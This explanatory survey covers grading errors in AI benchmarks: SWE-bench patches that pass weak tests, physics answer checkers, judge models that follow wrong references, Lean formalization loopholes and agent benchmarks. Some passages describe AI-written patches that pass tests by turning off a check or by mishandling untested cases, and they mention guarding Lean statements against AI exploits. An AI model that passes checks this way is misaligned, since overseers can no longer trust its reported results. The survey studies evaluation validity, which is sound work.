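Several studies have looked for invalid patches that pass the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 patches, written by three AI systems, that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all the tests in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something that worked with the human fix.

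They then built a tool called PatchDiff to compare the patches with the human fixes more closely. It uses a language model to write tests that pass with one version and fail with the other, and runs each test 20 times per version to rule out chance results. It found that 260 of the patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fixes.

One of these differences was a clear fault. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but under a certain setting it also rejected ordinary points. The human fix corrected the check. The AI system's patch turned the check off under that setting. This solved the reported problem but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which the benchmark's tests did not include.

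Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. One undecided patch addressed an issue about a crash when saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib. Both the patch and the human fix prevent the crash, but after reloading the figure, one part of it is available only with the human fix. The issue doesn't specify whether it should be. A difference like this makes a patch invalid only if a reader of the issue should have inferred the requirement.

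The researchers estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect. They got this figure by scaling up the 22 incorrect patches and adding those that only the full test suites caught. If all 51 undecided patches were also incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write extra tests. They looked for AI-written patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and two of the researchers reviewed the differences. In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. In the original test, x and y were missing together. One AI-written patch removed missing values from each column separately, so it passed that test but stopped with an error if only an x value was missing.

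Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite, the project found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 incorrect patches that had counted as passing. Some of these errors came from the software that reads SWE-bench results from a text log, rather than from the tests. It sometimes misread a line of explanation as the name of a test. Correcting this changed the result for 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

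Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed up with *SWE-ABS*, in which a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems, whereas the *UTBoost* tests rejected 105. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

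Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They inspected the new tests and found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details of the human fix. They repaired these tests, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but reported no category for valid patches.

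The paper's main example is also debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way, and the new test rejects 25 patches because they fail when the password isn't text, for instance when it is stored as a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

METR's maintainers instead judged whether they would accept each patch into the project. They reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, along with human fixes, without being told which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, and after an adjustment for that strictness, they would still have rejected about half of the AI patches. However, some of their objections concerned style and code quality. A clumsy patch that fixes the issue is still a valid solution, so the tests must have wrongly accepted fewer than half of the patches.

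### Repairing tests in both directions

The two kinds of error affect the same leaderboard. Loosening the unfair tests, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* did, would raise the scores of the top 30 submissions by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of its 30 systems by 14.6 points on average. Neither study applied the other's correction, so the net effect is unknown.

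*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of less common programming languages, graded the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches with the original and repaired tests, which shows the effect of each repair. In one task, three patches added support for a second text format, as the description asked. The original tests rejected all three because they converted the text differently from the human fix, and the repaired tests accepted them. In another task, a patch that had passed the original tests failed the repaired ones, because the new tests covered behaviour that the description explicitly required.

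Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, list the hidden requirements in its tests, and report a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The second score needs careful interpretation, because removing flawed tasks also changes how hard the benchmark is. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the tasks that *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged and 88% of the rest, so dropping the flagged tasks would raise their average from about 75% to 88%. That increase would come from removing both unfair tests and problems that are simply difficult.

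## Recognising equivalent answers in mathematics and science

Many benchmarks in mathematics and science ask for a number or a formula rather than a program or a patch, so the checker only has to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. But the same answer can be written in many forms, and two correct answers can differ because they use different units, sign conventions or definitions.

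### Five ways to compare two answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) describes two answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that automatic graders wrongly rejected. In the first problem, three touching balls tied together with a rope support a fourth, and each ball weighs P. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second.

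The second answer is a formula for the force between the ends of a polymer that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The polymer is a chain of n point masses joined by rigid links of length ℓ. If x is the distance between the ends and E(0) is the kinetic energy when x = 0, the reference answer is

F = 3E(0)x/(nℓ)²,

while the model's answer is

F = −(3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²)) × exp(3x²/(2n²ℓ²)).

These agree only if x is small compared with nℓ, which makes the exponential close to 1, and if the minus sign just means that the ends attract each other.

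String matching compares the characters and rejects both answers. A checker can instead parse each formula into a tree of operations and normalise it with fixed rules, such as sorting the factors or expanding (nℓ)² into n²ℓ². The tensions then match only if one of the rules removes square roots from denominators, and the forces still differ by a minus sign and an exponential. PHYBench, the benchmark with the rope problem, scores answers by the edit distance between the two expressions and gave the correct tension zero points.

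Symbolic simplification subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the result is zero. For the tensions, it is. For the forces, even without the minus sign, the difference is

(3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²)) × (exp(3x²/(2n²ℓ²)) − 1),

which is zero only at x = 0. The checker would accept this answer only if someone had told it to ignore signs and keep just the leading term for small x.

Numerical evaluation replaces the variables with numbers. With P = 10, both tensions come to 1.3608. The sizes of the forces differ by 0.015% at x = 0.01nℓ and by 45% at x = 0.5nℓ, so a checker that ignores signs and has a tolerance of 1% would accept the answer at the first point and reject it at the second.

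A judge model reads the question and both answers, so it can consider a phrase like "when x is small". It should accept both pairs, but it can make mistakes. The polymer question comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-written academic questions graded by a judge model. The judge marked the answer wrong even though the tested model had also written out the simpler formula for small x. The question mentions small x only when it describes a polymer at a fixed temperature, so a reader has to infer that the condition still applies.

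### Turning formulas into numbers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, avoids judge models by making every answer numerical. One problem was to find a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The team added values for quantities such as the refractive index and the axion's speed, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. They also supplied values for irrelevant quantities, presumably to avoid revealing which ones the formula needs. An agent can then use any notation, and the resulting numbers are hard to guess.

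Conventions can still cause difficulties with this approach. After the final runs, the team found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the answer key to accept the choices that agents had made. An agent that makes a different but equally valid choice could still fail. A third problem was hard to convert to numbers.

A numerical comparison also can't show which of two answers is wrong, so the scores depend on the human solutions being correct. Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, matched the answer key on 49 of the 50 problems.

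### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported how often questions, reference answers and graders were at fault in six physics benchmarks. For four of them, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and had physics PhD students review the 250 that it failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in two of the benchmarks, and one attempt in the others. Reviewers gave each case one of three labels:

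- a benchmark error, if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or the reference answer was wrong;
- a grader error, if the question and reference were sound but the checker had rejected a correct answer;
- a model error, if the model was wrong.

For CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) and CritPt (research-level problems), experts instead checked questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. Across all six benchmarks, the team counted 308 errors, of which 194 (63%) were benchmark errors, 95 (31%) grader errors and 19 (6%) model errors. They could not count grader errors for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt because the original verdicts on individual questions were unavailable.

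| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before → after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
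| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both grade with fixed rules, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. In one PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the model's answers scored zero even though they differed from the reference only in details such as "≈" instead of "=".

Some benchmark errors are easy to confirm. One HLE question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and its reference answer is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

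Other questions do not specify a convention that the answer depends on. A CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a model of interacting spins, with every coupling strength set to 1. Physicists write this model either with Pauli matrices σ or with spin operators S = σ/2. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them, and S × S = (σ × σ)/4, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The question does not say which convention to use, so a better method of comparing answers could not determine which one is right. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the energy in terms of Pauli matrices.

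Scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks. On HLE-Physics, removing questions could explain the whole rise. The original score of 47.3% means about 96 correct answers, and if these were all among the 116 questions that remained, the score on those questions would already have been 82%, higher than the corrected score. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often answered correctly where the reference was wrong, so the removed questions were not just ones it couldn't do. On PRISM-Physics, the same calculation gives at most 18%, so most of the rise must come from the new grading.

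Grading also matters most for CritPt. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems that the experts checked, when graded with the team's own judge and reference answers. Its official score on all 70 problems was 32.3%. Even if it had failed all 14 unchecked problems, its official score on the other 56 would be only 40%. The official answers are secret, so it is unclear whether the official grader or its answer key is at fault. Each of the team's replacement answers also came from a single reviewer. Anthropic separately corrected 31 problem statements and reported a score of 88.4% for a different model, Claude Fable 5.1.

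The audit could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct. In the four benchmarks reviewed by PhD students, nobody checked the 252 questions that the model had passed, so any such answers still count as correct in the corrected scores. A wrong answer to a flawed question also counted as a benchmark error, which lowers the share of errors attributed to the model. Two reviewers labelled 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those, they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

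### When the allowed range shrinks to a point

Numerical answers were also hard to grade in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published papers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), by the benchmark's Princeton team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when Claude Code replaced the team's own agent software, and then to 95% when the team corrected the grading and tasks.

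The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. By the standard formula, with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval for three runs is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s.

If the runs return 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, s = 0.1 and the checker accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But if the code is deterministic and returns 96.124991 every time, s = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the checker rejects 96.12 and even answers that differ only by floating-point rounding.

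Other tasks were ambiguous, or Opus 4.5 had solved them with a correct technique the designers hadn't expected. The team checked the affected answers by hand, accepted them in eight tasks, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These faults were less obvious when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures then were genuine. The team now recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand, but notes that changing the grading makes scores harder to compare over time.

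### Judge models that follow a wrong reference

A correct reference answer makes a judge model more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Three people had marked the same answers, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The models marked every answer once without a solution, once with the correct solution and once with a false one. The team made the false solutions by having a model alter the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number.

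The error is the average distance from the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The "committee" is the average of the five models' marks.

| Solution supplied | Committee's error | Range across the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.127 | 0.092–0.185 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.065–0.112 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.216–0.384 |

For comparison, the individual human markers had an average error of 0.051. Every model marked much worse with a false solution than with no solution.

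The models were partly following instructions, because the prompt told them to compare each answer with the supplied solution and be strict, but also to credit a clearly correct alternative method. They also had to give a mark without first writing out their reasoning, a step that had reduced one model's errors in a pilot. But benchmark judges usually receive similar instructions. If a judge follows a wrong reference solution, it rejects the correct answer, and the fault in the benchmark looks like a mistake by the model being tested.

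A correct reference doesn't prevent every error either. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the correct solution, this fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. These counts are too small to establish an increase, but they suggest that a reference helps judges spot wrong answers more than it helps them recognise unfamiliar correct ones. Even without a reference, all five models rejected 9.361 yards as the difference between 100 metres and 100 yards, which the textbook rounds to 9.4.

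One of the 13 apparent errors may be a matter of convention. The problem was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the water, about 4.2 million newtons, while the textbook's 28 million also includes the air pressing down on the water. The word "total" supports the textbook, but a reader could reasonably think the problem was only about the water.

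### Grading against several references

Having a single reference solution is a bigger problem when a benchmark grades the derivation as well as the answer. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) presents STEPSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems whose solutions combine text and images. Its checker compares each step of a model's derivation with the steps of a reference solution. If a problem has several reference solutions, the checker keeps the highest score across them.

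One problem asks for the angular momentum H of two masses rotating with angular velocity Ω. The first reference solution adds up m r × (Ω × r) for the two masses, where r is each mass's position. The second calculates an inertia tensor I and finds H = IΩ. The two methods are equivalent, because the tensor is defined to give the same sum, but they share few intermediate steps. GPT-5.4 used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, and both got the right answer. If there had been only one reference solution, one of these derivations would have had to match steps it did not need.

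Adding reference solutions takes expert work. For STEPSTEM, experts and a language model proposed alternative methods, and the experts kept only those that were correct and substantially different. Only 72 of the 283 problems have a second solution, and 14 have a third. Even three references may share a feature that a valid solution lacks. STEPSTEM is meant to test reasoning with images, so a model that writes only text gets no credit for the visual steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's derivations averaged 42.9 out of 100 when the final answer was correct, while those of GPT-5.4 with an image generator averaged 68.8 when the final answer was wrong.

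For olympiad proofs, many references already exist online. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, collected solutions from a mathematics forum and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs in five steps:

1. Sort the reference solutions for a problem into groups of similar ones.
2. Find the group closest to the submitted proof.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
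4. Divide seven points among those steps.
5. Look for errors in the submission, including contradictions with the reference, and award points.

On one set of proofs, a single request without a reference gave marks that were off by an average of 2.32 points out of 7. Giving every proof the average human mark would have been more accurate, with an error of 1.87. Adding the closest reference reduced the error only to 2.27. The best full procedures reduced it to between 1.26 and 1.33, so most of the improvement came from dividing up the points. On a second set, the reference alone reduced the error from 1.76 to 1.58, and the best full procedures reduced it to about 1.2. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test how much worse the procedure would be with only one reference to choose from.

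The extra steps add work, but the first, third and fourth do not depend on the submission, so a grader can do them once per problem and reuse the results. The fifth step treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the submission, so a correct proof that contradicts a wrong reference will lose points.

Graders can rely less on references if they list what a derivation must establish. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) does this for theoretical physics, with separate criteria for each part of a problem. Its criteria allow equivalent arguments and consistent alternative conventions, but a correct final expression is not enough, because the task is to derive it. On problems based on published results, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right on average but completed 68% of the problems. Of its 31 incorrect parts, 20 had missing or unsupported arguments.

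Some problems have no single correct answer. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes 18 problems from contests in which teams choose their own assumptions, and compares models' answers with those in 94 prizewinning papers, with between one and 18 papers per problem. Unlike STEPSTEM, it averages the scores over all the references, so it partly measures how typical an answer is. For example, one problem is whether momentum matters in tennis, and the answer is yes in ten of the 11 papers. A model therefore scores 0.909 for answering yes and 0.091 for answering no, although both answers appear in prizewinning papers. Wu and colleagues exclude such problems from their headline ranking.

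More references would not help if they all contained the same mistake. In another of the contest problems, dancers carry a long dragon around a U-turn, and no part of it may move faster than 2 m/s. Twelve models found the right peak value but lost points because it differed from the reference answer, which was wrong. Wu and colleagues discovered the mistake when they checked the reference answer and found that it broke the problem's speed limit.

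## Formal proofs and statements that say less than their authors meant

A program can check a proof written in a formal language, so no one has to judge it as they would a proof in ordinary language. AI benchmarks usually use Lean, whose users write statements and proofs as code and draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If it accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, however odd the proof looks. The kernel therefore can't reject a valid proof for taking an unexpected route, which can happen with software patches or physics derivations.

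The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel doesn't check whether that statement matches the intended problem. If the Lean version claims less than the original, a model can prove it correctly by a short route that would not solve the original.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` search command could make Lean drop a theorem without an error message, so the theorem seemed to pass although the kernel had never checked it. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark of 68 open conjectures by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses a stricter checker called Comparator. It runs the whole submission through the kernel again, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and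 requires the submitted statement to be identical to a trusted copy, which still has to be right itself.

### Arithmetic that stops at zero

Lean's operations always return a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. For example, 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are harmless as long as the person or model writing the statement accounts for them.

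One problem in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and asks for a proof that M is a proper subset of N. The claim is true in ordinary arithmetic. There, b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M contains the same numbers except 1.

The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all four values of b give 5. The next two values of b give 10 and 17. N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2, so N is now a proper subset of M. The claim is therefore false, and no model can prove the statement as written.

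Zero can also make a hard problem trivial. Another FormalMATH problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The first four terms are 2, 2, 6 and 12, and the task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive, so its assumption also covers n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, which makes the sum 0, whereas 2⁰ = 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1, and anything follows from this contradiction. A valid proof only has to apply the assumption to n = 0, and the same argument would also prove that n never divides aₙ.

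An early version of the benchmark CombiBench had a similar fault. One problem assumed that a repeating sequence had no period shorter than N, but the Lean statement counted 0 as a period, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps.

### Audits of benchmark statements

Such faults are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and that most of the problems were easier in Lean than in the original. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8%) in published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics.

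Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched more widely, running automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most were warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. Only 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of a fault. About half of those seem to come from ProverBench, whose files declare axioms that a model could cite instead of proving anything. The totals also count some problems several times, because seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F. In the full FormalMATH set, the checks proved 141 faults, but they can't detect a translation that makes mathematical sense but differs from the original.

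Several miniF2F translations leave out part of the task:

- A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases where the two sides are equal. A widely used Lean version asks only for the inequality.
- A 1981 problem defines a function f and asks for f(4, 1981). The Lean version asks for a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1).
- An easier problem defines a \* b as aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 \* 6. One version asks only for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

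Deciding whether a statement is faulty takes mathematical judgement, and one of the audit's examples is doubtful. In a textbook exercise, T is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, and the task is to show that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the result needs it. But the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that the null space has a complement U in any vector space. Every vector v is then a sum u + k with u in U and T(k) = 0, so T(v) = T(u). The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

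Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two small proving models. Neither model solved any of the faulty versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many statements were too weak, the models they tested had lower pass rates on the corrected version. In a benchmark with both kinds of fault, these effects could offset each other and leave a plausible score.

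### Loopholes in Erdős problems

Sometimes the loophole is in the original problem. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, on problem 124. Within hours it had written a proof in Lean.

The problem concerns whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, listed in increasing order from 1, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The question is whether, for any such numbers, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from their list of powers, using each entry at most once.

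The answer is yes. Let x be the next entry in the list. For each chosen number d, the powers listed so far are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, and the next power dᵐ is at least x. The listed powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summed over all the chosen numbers, the entries before x have a total S of at least x − 1. If those entries can make every number from 0 to S, then including x extends the range to S + x without a gap. The range therefore grows forever. The proof is an application of Brown's criterion, a known result.

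In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the chosen numbers must have no common factor and the powers start at dᵏ for some k of at least 1. Without the 1s and other small powers, the entries before x can add up to less than x − 1, so the short argument fails. The easier version comes from two problem collections that Erdős published in 1997. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev used Aristotle.

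In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He added that it was the easier of two versions and that the proof did not appear to bear on the harder one. He also wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this speculation.

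Alexeev's Lean statement was a slightly stronger form of the question on the website, which followed Erdős's 1997 wording, so it is misleading for Ammanamanchi and colleagues to call the case a misformalization. Aristotle's proof solves the problem as stated in Lean, but whether it also solves the intended problem depends on what Erdős meant.

Mathematicians dealt with the loophole in problem 728 by repairing the question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. If b can be as large as n, the problem is easy, because setting b = n makes both products equal to a!n!, so the condition always holds and the gap is a. The website's community worked out what Erdős had probably meant, and Tao reported that an AI system solved that version more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first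 attempt. Tao later noted that the methods of an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance also solve it. He thought the poor original wording was part of the reason no one had explicitly addressed the problem before the AI system did.

Even a list of formally proved results can need interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine of them, from seven problems. They consider only four of the seven problems unambiguously solved. Of the other three, the agent had settled two of the three parts of one problem and proved only a variant of another. The last problem used the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under a second, while a third remained open.

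### Proving each statement from the other

Researchers also test models on translating mathematics into Lean, a task called autoformalization. If a benchmark supplies a trusted reference translation, the checker has to decide whether a model's version is equivalent to it. An obvious test is to try to prove in Lean that each statement implies the other.

A test that treats two statements as equivalent when each can be proved from the other accepts pairs with unrelated meanings. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". To prove that the first implies the second, one can ignore the first and prove the second directly. The reverse works the same way, so the two theorems are logically equivalent, as are any two statements that a prover can prove. Any two statements that it can disprove are also equivalent, because a false assumption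 implies everything. A stronger prover can prove or disprove more statements, so the test distinguishes fewer of them.

Lean's built-in notion of sameness, definitional equality, excludes some expressions that are provably equal. Lean checks it by unfolding definitions and comparing the results, so n + 0 counts as the same as n, but 0 + n does not.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, introduced a method between these extremes, called BEq. To check whether statement Q implies statement P, it works as follows:

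1. Assume Q without proof.
2. Try to prove P with `exact?`, a command that searches for one fact that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, have a language model write several short proofs using only eleven basic proof commands.
4. Accept the implication if a proof works and uses Q.

BEq then swaps P and Q, and counts the statements as equivalent only if both directions succeed. In one example, the theorem is that a finite group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One statement expresses "even" as "leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2", while the other uses Mathlib's definition. The proof converts one form of "even" into the other and applies the assumed statement. Because the proof contains no group theory, it is good evidence that the two statements mean the same thing.

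Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs of statements, of which experts considered 70 equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of those and none of the other 130, so it agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the pairs. Its true false-acceptance rate could still be around 2%, because the test included only 130 non-equivalent pairs. A judge model, DeepSeek-V2.5, voted repeatedly on each pair and accepted 60 of the 70 equivalent pairs but also 25 of the other 130.

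Later tests found more false rejections. Poiroux and colleagues developed BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed set of proof strategies, so the method takes less compute and is repeatable. BEq+ accepted just under half of the correct translations in a set of 3,752 pairs, so a rejection is weak evidence that a particular translation is wrong. It is still useful for comparing translation systems, because its average scores for 65 combinations of model and method correlated strongly with human grading (0.974).

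BEq+ can also accept a statement with almost no content. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two disjoint open sets. The candidate is only that two closed sets with no points in common are disjoint, which repeats its own assumption. To derive the reference from the candidate, BEq+ used the candidate only to show that the sets were disjoint, which the reference already assumed, and then applied a Mathlib theorem that proves the reference directly.

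Li and colleagues therefore examine how a finished proof uses the assumed statement. Their relation, SemantEq, allows four kinds of step: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and weakening a statement. A proof may move a division by 90 from outside a sum to each of its terms, but it may not add "and 2 + 2 = 4" to a theorem, even though the result is logically equivalent. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) proposes another intermediate relation, which matches the parts of two statements and requires a proof that the matched parts are equivalent.

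The table compares the results, including a separate test of BEq in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025). Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people labelled equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the method accepted.

| Method | Tested by | Pairs | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEq | Liu and colleagues | 200 | 100% | 72.9% |
| BEq | *GTED*, miniF2F | 205 | 98.3% | 46.7% |
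| BEq | *GTED*, ProofNet | 93 | 100% | 16.3% |
| BEq+ | Poiroux and colleagues | 3,752 | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| BEq+ | Li and colleagues | 1,303 | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq's own search | Li and colleagues | 1,303 | 100% | 65.6% |

The last two rows use labels revised by Li and colleagues, who changed 102 pairs from equivalent to different. With the original labels, SemantEq's search has a recall of 51.4% and BEq+ has a recall of 48.8%.

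Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. With no restrictions on method, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent, which confirms that the simple test fails with a strong prover. SemantEq's audit of the proofs rejected all 104 pairs and accepted up to 81% of 407 equivalent ones. Li and colleagues had reviewed the labels of most of the 104 pairs because their own tools had not accepted them. The set therefore contains few pairs that could have exposed a false acceptance, which makes the perfect result weaker evidence than it seems.

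All these methods compare a candidate with a reference, so a candidate that copies a mistake in the reference will pass. When an open problem has no trusted formal statement to compare with, someone has to read the Lean code. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the formal proof for Erdős problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed every statement the team had translated automatically. Where Erdős's wording allowed several interpretations, Bloom chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

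## Agents that reach the goal by an unforeseen route

When an agent rebooks a flight or edits a spreadsheet, a checker can grade the final state of the database or computer, or the record of the agent's actions. There are usually several ways to complete such a task, but designers often base the expected result on only one.

### Grading a database, a list of actions or a record

τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, has tasks set in a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to read and change the company's records, and must follow a written policy. As *τ²-Bench* (2025) explains, customers in the phone company tasks can act too, for example by switching off aeroplane mode on a simulated phone. If the complaint is that mobile data doesn't work, the checker looks at the state of the customer's phone after the conversation.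 Any sequence of actions that fixes the problem can therefore pass.

The shop and airline tasks leave less room for alternative solutions. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses τ²-bench to test trained models, the final database must exactly match an expected one. Suppose a customer asks for any morning flight on Tuesday and two flights qualify. The expected database shows a booking on only one of them, so an agent that books the other fails.

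*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a second measure for these tasks, the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. Suppose the expected actions are to look up the customer, look up the booking, search for flights and change the booking. An agent that already has the booking details from the customer might skip the second step. It would score 75%, even though the final database is correct. If a pass requires all four actions, the checker rejects a valid route, much as some software tests reject a patch for using a different function name.

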